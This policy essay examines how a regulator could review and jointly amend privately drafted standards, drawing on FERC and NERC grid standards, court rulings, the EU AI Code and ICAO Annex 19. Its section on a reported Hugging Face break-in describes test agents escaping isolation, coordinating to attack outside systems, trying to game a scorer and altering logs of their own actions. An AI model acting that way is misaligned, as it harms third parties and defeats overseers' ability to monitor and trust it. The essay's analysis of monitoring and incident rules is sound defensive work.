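The American grid has the longest record of a public regulator checking binding standards that a private body drafts. In 2003 a blackout cut power to more than 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Two years later Congress gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) the final say on grid standards by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. FERC then chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to draft them.

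NERC's teams of industry experts write a standard, and companies and other interested parties vote on it. NERC then files it with FERC. Under section 215, in Title 16 of the U.S. Code, FERC may approve a standard that is fair, reasonable and in the public interest. It must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but it may not defer to NERC about effects on competition. That exception makes sense because the firms that know most about a technical rule may also profit from one that hurts their rivals.

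If FERC disapproves of any part of a standard, it must remand the standard to NERC. It can't rewrite the text, but it can order NERC to submit a standard on a specific matter. *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC*, a legal article about the statute, discusses how far FERC may go in prescribing what that standard contains. An order that dictated every number would amount to rewriting the text. FERC's procedural rule also covers deadlines for a revised text after a remand, so that NERC can't put off the revision indefinitely.

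The statute also has a rule for conflicts between standards and other obligations. If a new standard contradicts an operating agreement that FERC approved earlier for a transmission organisation, the organisation keeps following the agreement until FERC finds a conflict and orders a change, and the change takes effect. If the standard needs to change, FERC orders NERC to modify it. An AI statute needs a similar rule so that a developer that finds a contradiction knows which text to follow until someone resolves it.

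### Order No. 901

In October 2023 FERC used its power to order standards on a large scale, for what engineers call inverter-based resources. These include solar farms, batteries and most modern wind turbines, which connect to the grid through inverters, devices that convert direct current to alternating current. When a fault makes the voltage dip for a fraction of a second, some of these resources stop supplying power, which makes the disturbance worse. The first binding standards dated from 2007, when nearly all power came from large spinning generators that behave differently.

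FERC's *Reliability Standards To Address Inverter-Based Resources* (2023), known as Order No. 901, covered data sharing, computer model validation, planning and operational studies, and performance during disturbances. FERC described the problems to solve and let NERC propose a different solution if it worked equally well. It gave NERC 90 days to produce a work plan, accepted NERC's suggestions on how to group the work, and set three deadlines.

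| Deadline | Subjects | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2024 | Performance and monitoring of disturbances | FERC had approved the new standards by July 2025 |
| 4 November 2025 | Data sharing and model validation | FERC approved five standards in February 2026 |
| 4 November 2026 | Planning and operational studies | Votes under way in July and August 2026 |

The progress entries draw on *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901* (Henry, 2026) and *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), both from Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in most of Texas.

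Several teams worked in parallel and needed a shared vocabulary. A proposed definition of "inverter-based resource" won only 43.82% in a vote that closed in January 2024, according to Texas RE. FERC approved a definition in February 2025, five months before it approved the main standard that relied on it. For the second deadline, NERC filed new definitions along with the standards. The definitions separate "model validation", which compares a simulation with measurements, from "model verification", which checks a model against the equipment's design and settings. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) approved the whole package at once. Two of the standards also require the models that grid operators use day to day to be consistent with those that planners use.

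The hardest standard to pass was PRC-029, which requires inverter-based resources to "ride through" a disturbance by staying connected and operating. It failed three ballots. The New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2024) reports that it got 52.89% in August 2024, while a related standard on analysing performance problems passed with 76.11%. Approval normally requires two-thirds. NERC had warned voters in its *Project 2020-02 Modifications to PRC-024 (Generator Ride-through)* (2024) that the August ballot was the last ordinary one before its board might step in.

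Three days after the vote closed, the board used, for the first time, a power that had been in NERC's rules for over a decade. NERC's *Board Invokes Special Standards Authority for First Time* (2024) describes the procedure. NERC would hold a technical conference in early September, revise the draft and put it to one more vote, all within 45 days. If the revised draft got 60% support, the board could adopt the standard itself. The August draft would have failed even at that lower threshold, so NERC also had to persuade more voters.

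It did so partly by relaxing the requirements. At the conference, owners of existing equipment said that much of it could not meet the requirements on frequency, the rate at which the current alternates. NERC exempted that equipment, as it already planned to do for the voltage requirements. The standard passed on the fourth ballot, and NERC filed it on the day of the deadline.

### FERC's ruling on PRC-029

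FERC published its proposal to approve the standard, received 20 sets of comments and approved it in July 2025. Its decision, *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025), shows how much a late consultation can reveal. Some commenters warned that certain wind farms connected by high-voltage direct current could not comply without risking heat damage. Others pointed out that the exemption covered equipment already in service but not projects that had bought their equipment and were still under construction.

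The Danish wind developer Ørsted asked for a remand. FERC refused but told NERC to consider both problems and report back within 12 months. It ordered NERC to clarify, by the same date, what evidence an owner needs to claim an exemption. It also asked for a later study of how the exemptions affect reliability. FERC noted that nobody had raised the two problems in response to its earlier orders. Ørsted and the utility Dominion said the drafters had received comments about the unfinished projects and ignored them. If they were right, written replies during drafting might have saved a year.

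FERC's answer to complaints about the wording was less convincing. The New York State Reliability Council argued that one requirement, read literally, obliged a plant to keep running at zero voltage indefinitely. The consultancy Elevate said obeying one paragraph could mean breaking another. FERC found the standard clear enough, but it encouraged NERC to consider small changes and told enforcers to use their discretion.

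Testing the standard against a hypothetical power cut could have exposed the first problem in an afternoon, and adding one sentence might have fixed it. FERC had no power to add that sentence, and sending the standard back would have delayed something it considered urgent. An AI regulator should therefore have a narrow power to correct a standard if the committee agrees within, say, 14 days. Leaving an obvious error to inspectors' discretion is a poor substitute, because a developer can't know in advance which inspector it will get.

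The episode also shows that a deadline from the regulator can move a process forward after voting has blocked it, but not that the resulting text is better. The Louisiana Public Service Commission thought that the exemption for old equipment could undermine reliability, and FERC ordered its study because the effect was still unknown.

Even with the special procedure, about 21 months passed between the order and approval of the standard. That delay may be tolerable for power plants that run for decades, but AI developers would release several models in that time. Mitchell (2026), in *NERC’s MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*, reports that NERC's board accepted plans to speed up the process through simpler voting, pools of experts and faster routes for urgent standards.

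### When standards should take effect together

PRC-029 was paired with a new version of PRC-024, an older standard that had covered both spinning generators and inverter-based resources. The new version dropped inverter-based resources because PRC-029 would cover them. Several grid operators told FERC that the removal made sense only if PRC-029 applied instead. FERC approved both standards and retired the old PRC-024 in the same decision. If it had approved only the new PRC-024, neither standard would have covered inverter-based resources.

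The regulator can work out similar pairs from the register of hand-offs. A standard that can't operate without something from another should take effect at the same time as that other standard, or after it. Theft reports and interim security controls don't need capability levels, so they can start before the rest.

If the regulator holds back every standard until the last one is ready, one late standard delays them all. Suppose three standards each have an independent 80% chance of passing the check on time. The chance that all three do is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the regulator should expect a delay about half the time. In practice the chances won't be fully independent, because one bad definition may cause two drafts to fail. Even so, the regulator shouldn't delay the incident standard over a dispute about test methods.

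A standard can also become law before firms have to comply with it. FERC left the compliance dates to NERC's drafters, who know how long equipment takes to replace. But it reviews each plan, and wants all the standards under Order No. 901 in force well before 2030. It also told NERC to stagger the dates so that companies wouldn't have to meet every requirement at once. An AI regulator could let the security committee propose giving firms 60 days to add new access controls, then check that the evaluation standard doesn't depend on those controls being in place on day 1.

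### How far private bodies may write the law

American courts accept private help in writing rules if a public authority stays in charge. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a system in which coal producers proposed prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them.

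A regulator's power to reject standards may be too narrow to satisfy the courts. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2022), a federal appeals court struck down a law under which a private authority wrote rules for horse racing. The Federal Trade Commission could reject a rule for conflicting with the statute but not for being bad policy, and it couldn't change the rules itself. Congress then gave the commission power to change them, and another appeals court upheld the amended law. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court accepted a private company's role in running a telecommunications fund because the public agency kept the power to decide.

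FERC can't rewrite standards either, but it can reject one on public-interest grounds and order a replacement, which gives it much more control than the racing law originally provided. A new AI statute would be safer if it also gave the regulator a reserve power to modify standards, though the regulator might never use it.

In Europe, the courts have focused on the legal status of a privately written standard once the Commission cites it. *James Elliott Construction v. Irish Asphalt* (2016) arose after faulty stone under a Dublin youth centre cracked its floors and ceilings. The EU's Court of Justice held that it could interpret the harmonised standard for the stone, because the standard formed part of EU law even though a private body had written it. The court didn't decide whether judges could strike down a standard. Still, a regulator should expect judges to rule on what "level 3" means,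 possibly with only one of its three standards in front of them. A shared vocabulary with legal force would help them reach the same answer in each case.

If a standard is law, people need to be able to read it. In *Public.Resource.Org v. Commission*, the 2024 disclosure ruling that the European Ombudsman cited, two non-profits had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toys. The Commission had refused in order to protect the standards bodies' copyright. The court put the public interest first but left the copyright in place. An earlier ruling on cigarette tests, *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022), went further on publication, holding that technical standards the EU had not published in its Official Journal could not bind the public at large, though they could bind companies with access to them.

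American law is moving in a similar direction. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed Public.Resource.Org to post free copies of standards that the government had incorporated into law. But standards bodies pay for much of their work by selling copies, so they would need another source of money if access were free.

For AI, the regulator should pay for the drafting and obtain the right to publish the texts before the committees begin. It should also check what those texts cite, because a free security standard isn't fully public if it requires developers to follow a document costing several hundred dollars. The committee can, with permission, copy the necessary requirements into its own text, or the regulator can buy the right to publish the cited document.

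### Experts of the regulator's own

An official without technical training can check clauses against the statute and notice that two deadlines clash, but she can't tell whether a two-hour test misses dangerous models. If she relies on the committee for that judgement, the regulator has the final say formally but not in practice, which is what the American courts worry about.

FERC regulated mainly energy markets before section 215. Over eighteen months it set up an Office of Electric Reliability, certified NERC and approved the first 83 standards. An AI regulator should likewise recruit its experts before the drafts arrive, at least two for each subject so that one person's opinion doesn't decide the matter. It will have to compete for them with the laboratories, whose pay it probably can't match. Borrowing staff from a government testing institute would help, as long as they haven't served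 on the committee whose work they check.

### Whether a strong check makes the committees pointless

An engineer may be unwilling to spend 240 hours drafting a standard if an official can overrule her in January. And if the regulator has experts who can judge the text, it may seem simpler for them to write it.

Checking standards takes much less work than writing them. If three committees have 20 members each and every member spends 240 hours, writing takes 14,400 hours. If six officials each spend 140 hours a month for four and a half months, checking takes 3,780 hours, about a quarter as many. The officials can also ask a committee why it chose a number, which is easier than working out the right number themselves. FERC relied on this division of work when commenters wanted PRC-029 to match a voluntary engineering standard more closely. It left the choice to NERC's process because nobody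 had shown that NERC's version would fail to protect the grid.

The objection does apply to a regulator that rewrites freely. Firms would save their best arguments and evidence for the officials and treat committee drafts as starting points for negotiation. To prevent this, the regulator should announce in January, with the scope documents, its grounds for rejecting a text: the text breaches the statute, contradicts another standard, fails the trial or leaves the public in serious danger. Except in an emergency, the regulator should send a text back to the committee before rewriting it. It should also refuse to consider evidence that a firm deliberately kept from the committee, unless the evidence concerns a serious danger.

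NERC's experience gives little sign that a strong regulator drives people away, though it doesn't settle the question. Membership of the group that votes on NERC's standards fell by 15% between 2017 and 2024, according to its *Request for Feedback* (2025), but most of that period came before the board first used its special authority. The same paper reports complaints that the process takes more time than some companies can spare, so long meetings and repeated ballots may discourage volunteers more than the prospect of being overruled.

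## Reviewing and amending the standards together

The regulator's check covers only the editions officials have read. When a committee later amends one standard, the other two stay the same, so clauses that were consistent may now contradict each other.

This can happen even when everyone is careful. Under the repaired rules on stolen weights, a developer has 7 days to set up interim controls after a test result gives its model a provisional level. Suppose the evaluation committee decides a year later that evaluators should repeat the test every Monday, with each result replacing the one before. The change is sensible, but even though the security standard stays the same, a developer can now argue that each Monday's result sets a new provisional level and restarts the 7 days, so the controls never fall due.

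The more amendments the committees make, the more likely it is that one will contradict another standard. If each of three committees makes four amendments a year, and one amendment in ten contradicts a clause in another standard, the chance of at least one contradiction within a year is 1 − 0.9<sup>12</sup>, or about 72%.

### One procedure for every change

The regulator can prevent much of this by putting every amendment through the same five steps, whichever standard it concerns:

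1. A firm, an inspector, a committee or a member of the public sends the coordinating board a request that names the clause, describes the problem and proposes new wording.
2. The board's secretary searches the register of hand-offs and the shared vocabulary for clauses in the other standards that rely on the one in question.
3. The secretary notifies the committees responsible for those clauses. Within 14 days, each committee either sends the changes its own standard would need or confirms in writing that it needs none.
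4. The regulator makes one decision on the request and all the resulting changes, with the same powers it has over a new standard.
5. The regulator publishes the amended texts on the same day, with new version numbers and a list of the editions that work together.

In the weekly test example, the search would find the security clause because that clause relies on the provisional level. The security committee could then add that the seven days run from the first result above the threshold. The register won't contain every hand-off, so the secretary should also send all the committees a one-line notice of each request.

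Version numbers matter because three standards with three editions each can combine in 27 ways, and the regulator will have checked only a few of them. It should therefore approve numbered sets:

| Set | Evaluation | Security | Incident | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 February |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1 August |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1 February of the next year |

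When one standard refers to another, the reference should mean the edition in the same set. The undated references between two of the European drafts are not tied to a specific edition.

### Corrections, interpretations and amendments

The full procedure is too slow for an emergency and more than a misprint needs. The regulator could treat four kinds of change differently:

| Kind | Example | Who decides | How long it lasts |
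|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | "Clause 7.2" should be "clause 7.3" | The regulator, if the committee agrees within 14 days | Permanently |
| Interpretation | Whether using a model to grade another model's test counts as "deployment" | The regulator, after hearing every committee that uses the term | Until an amendment replaces it |
| Ordinary amendment | A developer must report stolen weights within 48 hours instead of 72 | The regulator, after the five steps | Permanently |
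| Emergency amendment | A ban on a tool that has let models out of their test environments | The regulator alone, which tells the committees the same day | 90 days, renewable once |

A change is a correction only if a firm that already read the clause as the committee intended would not have to do anything differently.

Interpretations are harder to limit, because a regulator that finds amendments slow may start to rewrite the standards through its answers to questions about them. It should choose only between meanings that the words already allow, and publish every answer so that all firms get the same one. A security engineer might ask whether using a model as a grader counts as deployment, to find out which protections apply. If it does, the developer also has to finish its pre-deployment tests before using the model that way, so the evaluation committee should see the question before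 the regulator answers.

An emergency amendment needs an end date so that the regulator has to go back to the committees. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs of the EU's Code of Practice wanted to allow emergency updates "only in very rare and exceptional cases". A temporary amendment to one standard can also contradict another standard. If the security standard bans a tool for 90 days and the evaluation standard requires that tool for a test, evaluators need an exemption that starts and ends on the same days as the ban.

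### Review by calendar and by trigger

A calendar review takes place on a fixed date, even if nobody has complained, while a triggered review follows an event such as an accident. The EU's Code allows for both. According to the European Commission, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and may update it in response to new technology, changed risks or experience with the rules.

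The Code's chairs wanted regular reviews because developers could plan for them. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, argued in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, that regular updates would also let companies deal with immediate risks without having to guess what the technology will look like years ahead. But someone has to organise the updates, and the think tank interface listed creating a process for this among the tasks that the Code's success depended on.

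The Code sets a shorter interval of 12 months for developers to reassess their own safety frameworks. A developer must do so sooner if it has reason to believe that its framework is no longer adequate, for example after a near miss involving another company's similar model. Each update must have a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why.

Reviewers also need the power to correct the problems they find. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its coverage thresholds but not lower them, so if officials found that smaller models had become dangerous, they could not extend the law to cover them.

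AI models can become much more capable between reviews. One measure of capability is a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that time horizons were doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, they would grow 8-fold in one year and 64-fold in two.

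Suppose the hardest tasks in a hacking test take an expert 16 hours, and the best model has a horizon of 2 hours when the regulator approves the standard. A year later, the model's successor would complete about half of the hardest tasks. After two years, the horizon would be 128 hours, and the test could no longer distinguish a capable model from an extremely capable one.

This is not a forecast. If the horizon doubled every seven months, it would grow only about 11-fold in two years, and if it doubled every three months, it would grow 256-fold. Long horizons are also hard to measure. METR, which developed the measure, warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. So a regulator can't set a review date just by extending the curve. It should start a review when the best models approach the top of a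 test, and could use triggers such as these:

- a model scores above 80% on a test that helps decide capability levels;
- a model escapes, even if it does no harm;
- evaluators reverse more than three in ten provisional findings;
- a firm or inspector shows that two clauses contradict each other.

The Code requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. A regulator could also schedule a review before the earliest estimated date.

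Review triggers work only for problems somebody has noticed. If no standard covers a new danger, there may be no test score or incident report to start a review. For frontier AI, an annual review of all the standards together seems a reasonable backstop, and a two-year gap seems too long.

### Why a standard should not fix one benchmark

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles that people can solve, shows how quickly a test can become outdated. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best score by a leading model was 0.50% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9% the same day on another harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the information a model keeps in view.

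ARC-AGI-3 isn't a safety test, but a dangerous-capability test could become outdated in the same way. If a standard had set level 3 at a score of 50% on such a benchmark, the threshold would have looked remote in March, and committees might have postponed the level 3 rules. Six months later a model would have passed it. The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% also means that a threshold is ambiguous unless the standard specifies the harness.

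The evaluation standard should describe the ability that defines each level and leave the choice of benchmark to a separate list. It might read:

> The regulator shall publish a list of approved tests for each capability level, with each test's software and time limit. When a model scores above 80% on a test, the evaluation committee shall propose a harder test within 60 days.

Replacing a test can move models from one level to another, so it has to go through the joint procedure like any other amendment. The evaluation committee should first run the old and new tests on the same models. If a model moves from level 2 to level 3 under the new test, its developer will need time to install stronger protection, and the security committee should know how many models are affected.

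### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents (AI models that act through software tools) broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

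The accounts of the cause differ slightly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies the search for solutions online as a primary cause. METR thinks the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents were trying to get round a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. The table compares the dates in OpenAI's technical report with the sample incident rule, which requires a telephone call within 24 hours once a developer has reason to believe its model has entered a system without the owner's permission.

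| 2026 | What happened | What the sample rule would have required |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access | Nothing, on those facts alone |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff on call traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop | Nothing |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that someone or something had taken control of a shared internal service, and took the service offline | Nothing, because the system was OpenAI's own |
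| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing yet, because OpenAI did not know |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face | Calls to Hugging Face and the regulator within 24 hours |

OpenAI could have obeyed this rule without preventing anything. The internet access in May would have counted as an escape under the sample vocabulary, and the sample register sends news of an escape to the evaluation and security committees. But the incident rule requires an escape to be reported only if the model enters somebody else's system. The sample texts therefore have a gap of their own, which a reader would find only by comparing all three.

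### Assigning the lessons to the three standards

OpenAI found that such behaviour doesn't always fit neatly into safety or security categories. Each lesson in the table below has one lead standard but also affects at least one other standard.

| What went wrong | Lead standard and possible change | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Agents kept trying to pass tasks that seemed impossible | Evaluation: check that tasks have solutions, and let a model stop and report a broken one | Security: a stuck agent may look for a way out |
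| A shared service gave agents a route to one another and to the internet | Security: treat every supporting service as a possible exit | Evaluation: state which tools each test really needs |
| Agents combined their work across separate tests | Evaluation: measure what groups of agents can do | Security: keep separate tests apart |
| OpenAI did not monitor the models' reasoning during these tests | Security: monitor every test of a dangerous ability | Incident: decide which alerts a developer must report |
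| Some agents altered the records of their own actions | Incident: keep evidence where a model can't reach it | Evaluation: a false record can hide a false result |
| Early warnings did not lead to a halt | Incident: require reports of escapes, and name who can stop a test | Evaluation and security: agree conditions for restarting it |

The first lesson affects capability levels too. Before the incident, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If all 198 are impossible, a model can score at most 78% (700 of 898) without cheating, so only a cheating model could cross an 80% threshold.

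Altered records are a smaller problem so far. METR found successful falsifications, all on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An evaluator who relies on a transcript still has to know that the tested model couldn't have edited it.

The hardest conflict is over whether developers may run a model without its usual safeguards. OpenAI had switched off several of them to measure what the models could do. It later found that its usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. In response, a security committee working alone might require the usual safeguards whenever a developer runs a model. But the evaluation standard requires tests both with and without safeguards, so no developer could comply with both standards.

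A joint amendment could treat safeguards that change a model's behaviour differently from monitoring that only watches it:

> **Evaluation:** An evaluator may switch off the safeguards on a model's behaviour only in a test environment that the security standard allows for that purpose.

> **Security:** The developer shall monitor every such test throughout and pause it if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

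> **Incident:** A developer shall report every escape to the regulator within 24 hours of discovering it, whether or not it has caused harm, and shall not restart the test until the regulator agrees.

OpenAI has adopted a similar 30-minute rule. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved that monitoring with knowledge of this incident, and a new kind of misbehaviour may be harder to catch. The security committee should test monitoring on cases that its designers haven't seen.

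METR could not settle this question. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they would cover, and the investigation did not include OpenAI's response or its planned repairs. Much of what outsiders know about the early warnings therefore comes from OpenAI. METR also acknowledged that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, though it stood by its conclusions.

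According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Under a binding incident standard, the regulator could appoint the investigators and define their scope, so they would depend less on an invitation from the company they were investigating.

### Aviation's Annex 19

A joint review will sometimes find the same rule in several standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, had rules on safety management, the systematic search for hazards before they cause accidents, in six annexes to the treaty on civil aviation, on subjects from pilots' licences to aerodromes. It dealt with this duplication by creating a new annex.

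ICAO worked in two phases after a safety conference in 2010. It first moved the shared rules into one text, Annex 19, with small changes for clarity and a few for consistency. Its council adopted the annex in February 2013, and the annex applied from that November. Most of the new and stronger requirements came in an amendment adopted in 2016. Separating the phases makes review easier, because a reader comparing the old and new texts can see whether a rule has moved or changed.

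ICAO's table *Where does Annex 19 first edition* traces each provision in Annex 19 to its source. One provision on countries' safety programmes replaced text from five annexes. The table marks a rule as a "transfer" if the old annex no longer contains it and as a "duplication" if both annexes do. Definitions such as "accident" and "incident" also stayed in the other annexes that used them, so anyone who later amends one can use the table to find the copies. ICAO amended the old annexes as needed and left rules that concerned only one kind of activity where they were.

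An AI regulator could do the same with record-keeping rules. If all three standards come to specify how long a developer must keep its logs, the regulator could move the common period into a base standard, delete it from the others, and leave special rules, such as those for weight transfers, in the security standard.

Annex 19 also has a useful version record. According to GlobalSpec, a table in the annex lists each amendment's main subjects and when it was adopted by the council, became effective and became applicable. The 2016 amendment applied from November 2019, three years and eight months after its adoption, and the amendment of June 2025 applied from 26 November 2026, 17 months after. National authorities and airlines may need that long. ICAO's experience supports consolidating rules, but an AI regulator would have to do it much faster.

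### Fast amendment and stable rules

Firms have good reasons to want stable rules. A developer may spend months building access controls to meet a security requirement, and an amendment just before it finishes can waste much of that work. Frequent changes also favour the largest developers, who can pay staff to track them. Each amendment can also introduce a contradiction.

However, a stable rule may protect nobody if models have advanced beyond what it was written to cover. A firm that has spent a year complying with an obsolete test gains little safety and may have a false sense of security.

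The regulator can reduce the conflict by bringing ordinary amendments into force on two fixed dates a year, such as 1 February and 1 August. An amendment that is ready at a random time would then wait three months on average and six at most. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow by about 68% during the average wait. The delay is a real drawback, but it seems acceptable for ordinary improvements because the regulator can use an emergency amendment for urgent dangers.

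Firms also need different amounts of time for different duties. A developer can start using a new report form within days but may need 60 days to change its access controls. If the standards changed during a test, an evaluator could find halfway through that her method was no longer valid, so a test should finish under the set of standards it began under unless it has become dangerous to continue.

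Duties can often stay the same while the details change. The duty "Protect level 3 weights against theft" might last for ten years, with a new list of approved tests every six months. But changing a test's difficulty can make that duty apply to twice as many models, so firms should have the same right to comment on the list as on the duty.

### Records that show whether review works

A regulator should keep records that could reveal a failure and publish them every year, because amending standards frequently doesn't necessarily improve them.

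| Record | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Days from a trigger to a decision | The wait grows each year | Hasty refusals shorten the average |
| Contradictions found after publication | Inspectors find more than the committees did beforehand | Firms may keep quiet about a contradiction that helps them |
| Emergency amendments renewed | Most need a second 90 days | Some emergencies really do last longer |
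| Incidents that resemble an earlier one | An amendment should have prevented them | Better reporting also raises the number |

The regulator can also rerun the trial cases from its original check whenever it approves a new set of standards. If inspectors who used to agree now disagree, the amendments have made the standards less clear. The regulator should add a case after each serious incident. The Hugging Face break-in would be a good one because the right answer changed between May and July.

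These records don't show how many contradictions everyone has missed, but the regulator can estimate the number by having two people search the same set separately. Suppose the first person finds 8 contradictions and the second finds 6, with 4 on both lists. The first person has found 4 of the second person's 6, or two-thirds. If she has also found two-thirds of all the contradictions, there are 8 ÷ ⅔ = 12 in total. Together they have found 8 + 6 − 4 = 10, so about 2 remain to be found.

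The estimate assumes that all contradictions are equally easy to find and that the two people don't influence each other. But both will probably spot the obvious ones, so the true number is likely to be higher than 12. If the estimate rises from one set to the next, the regulator should postpone ordinary amendments until the committees have resolved the existing contradictions.
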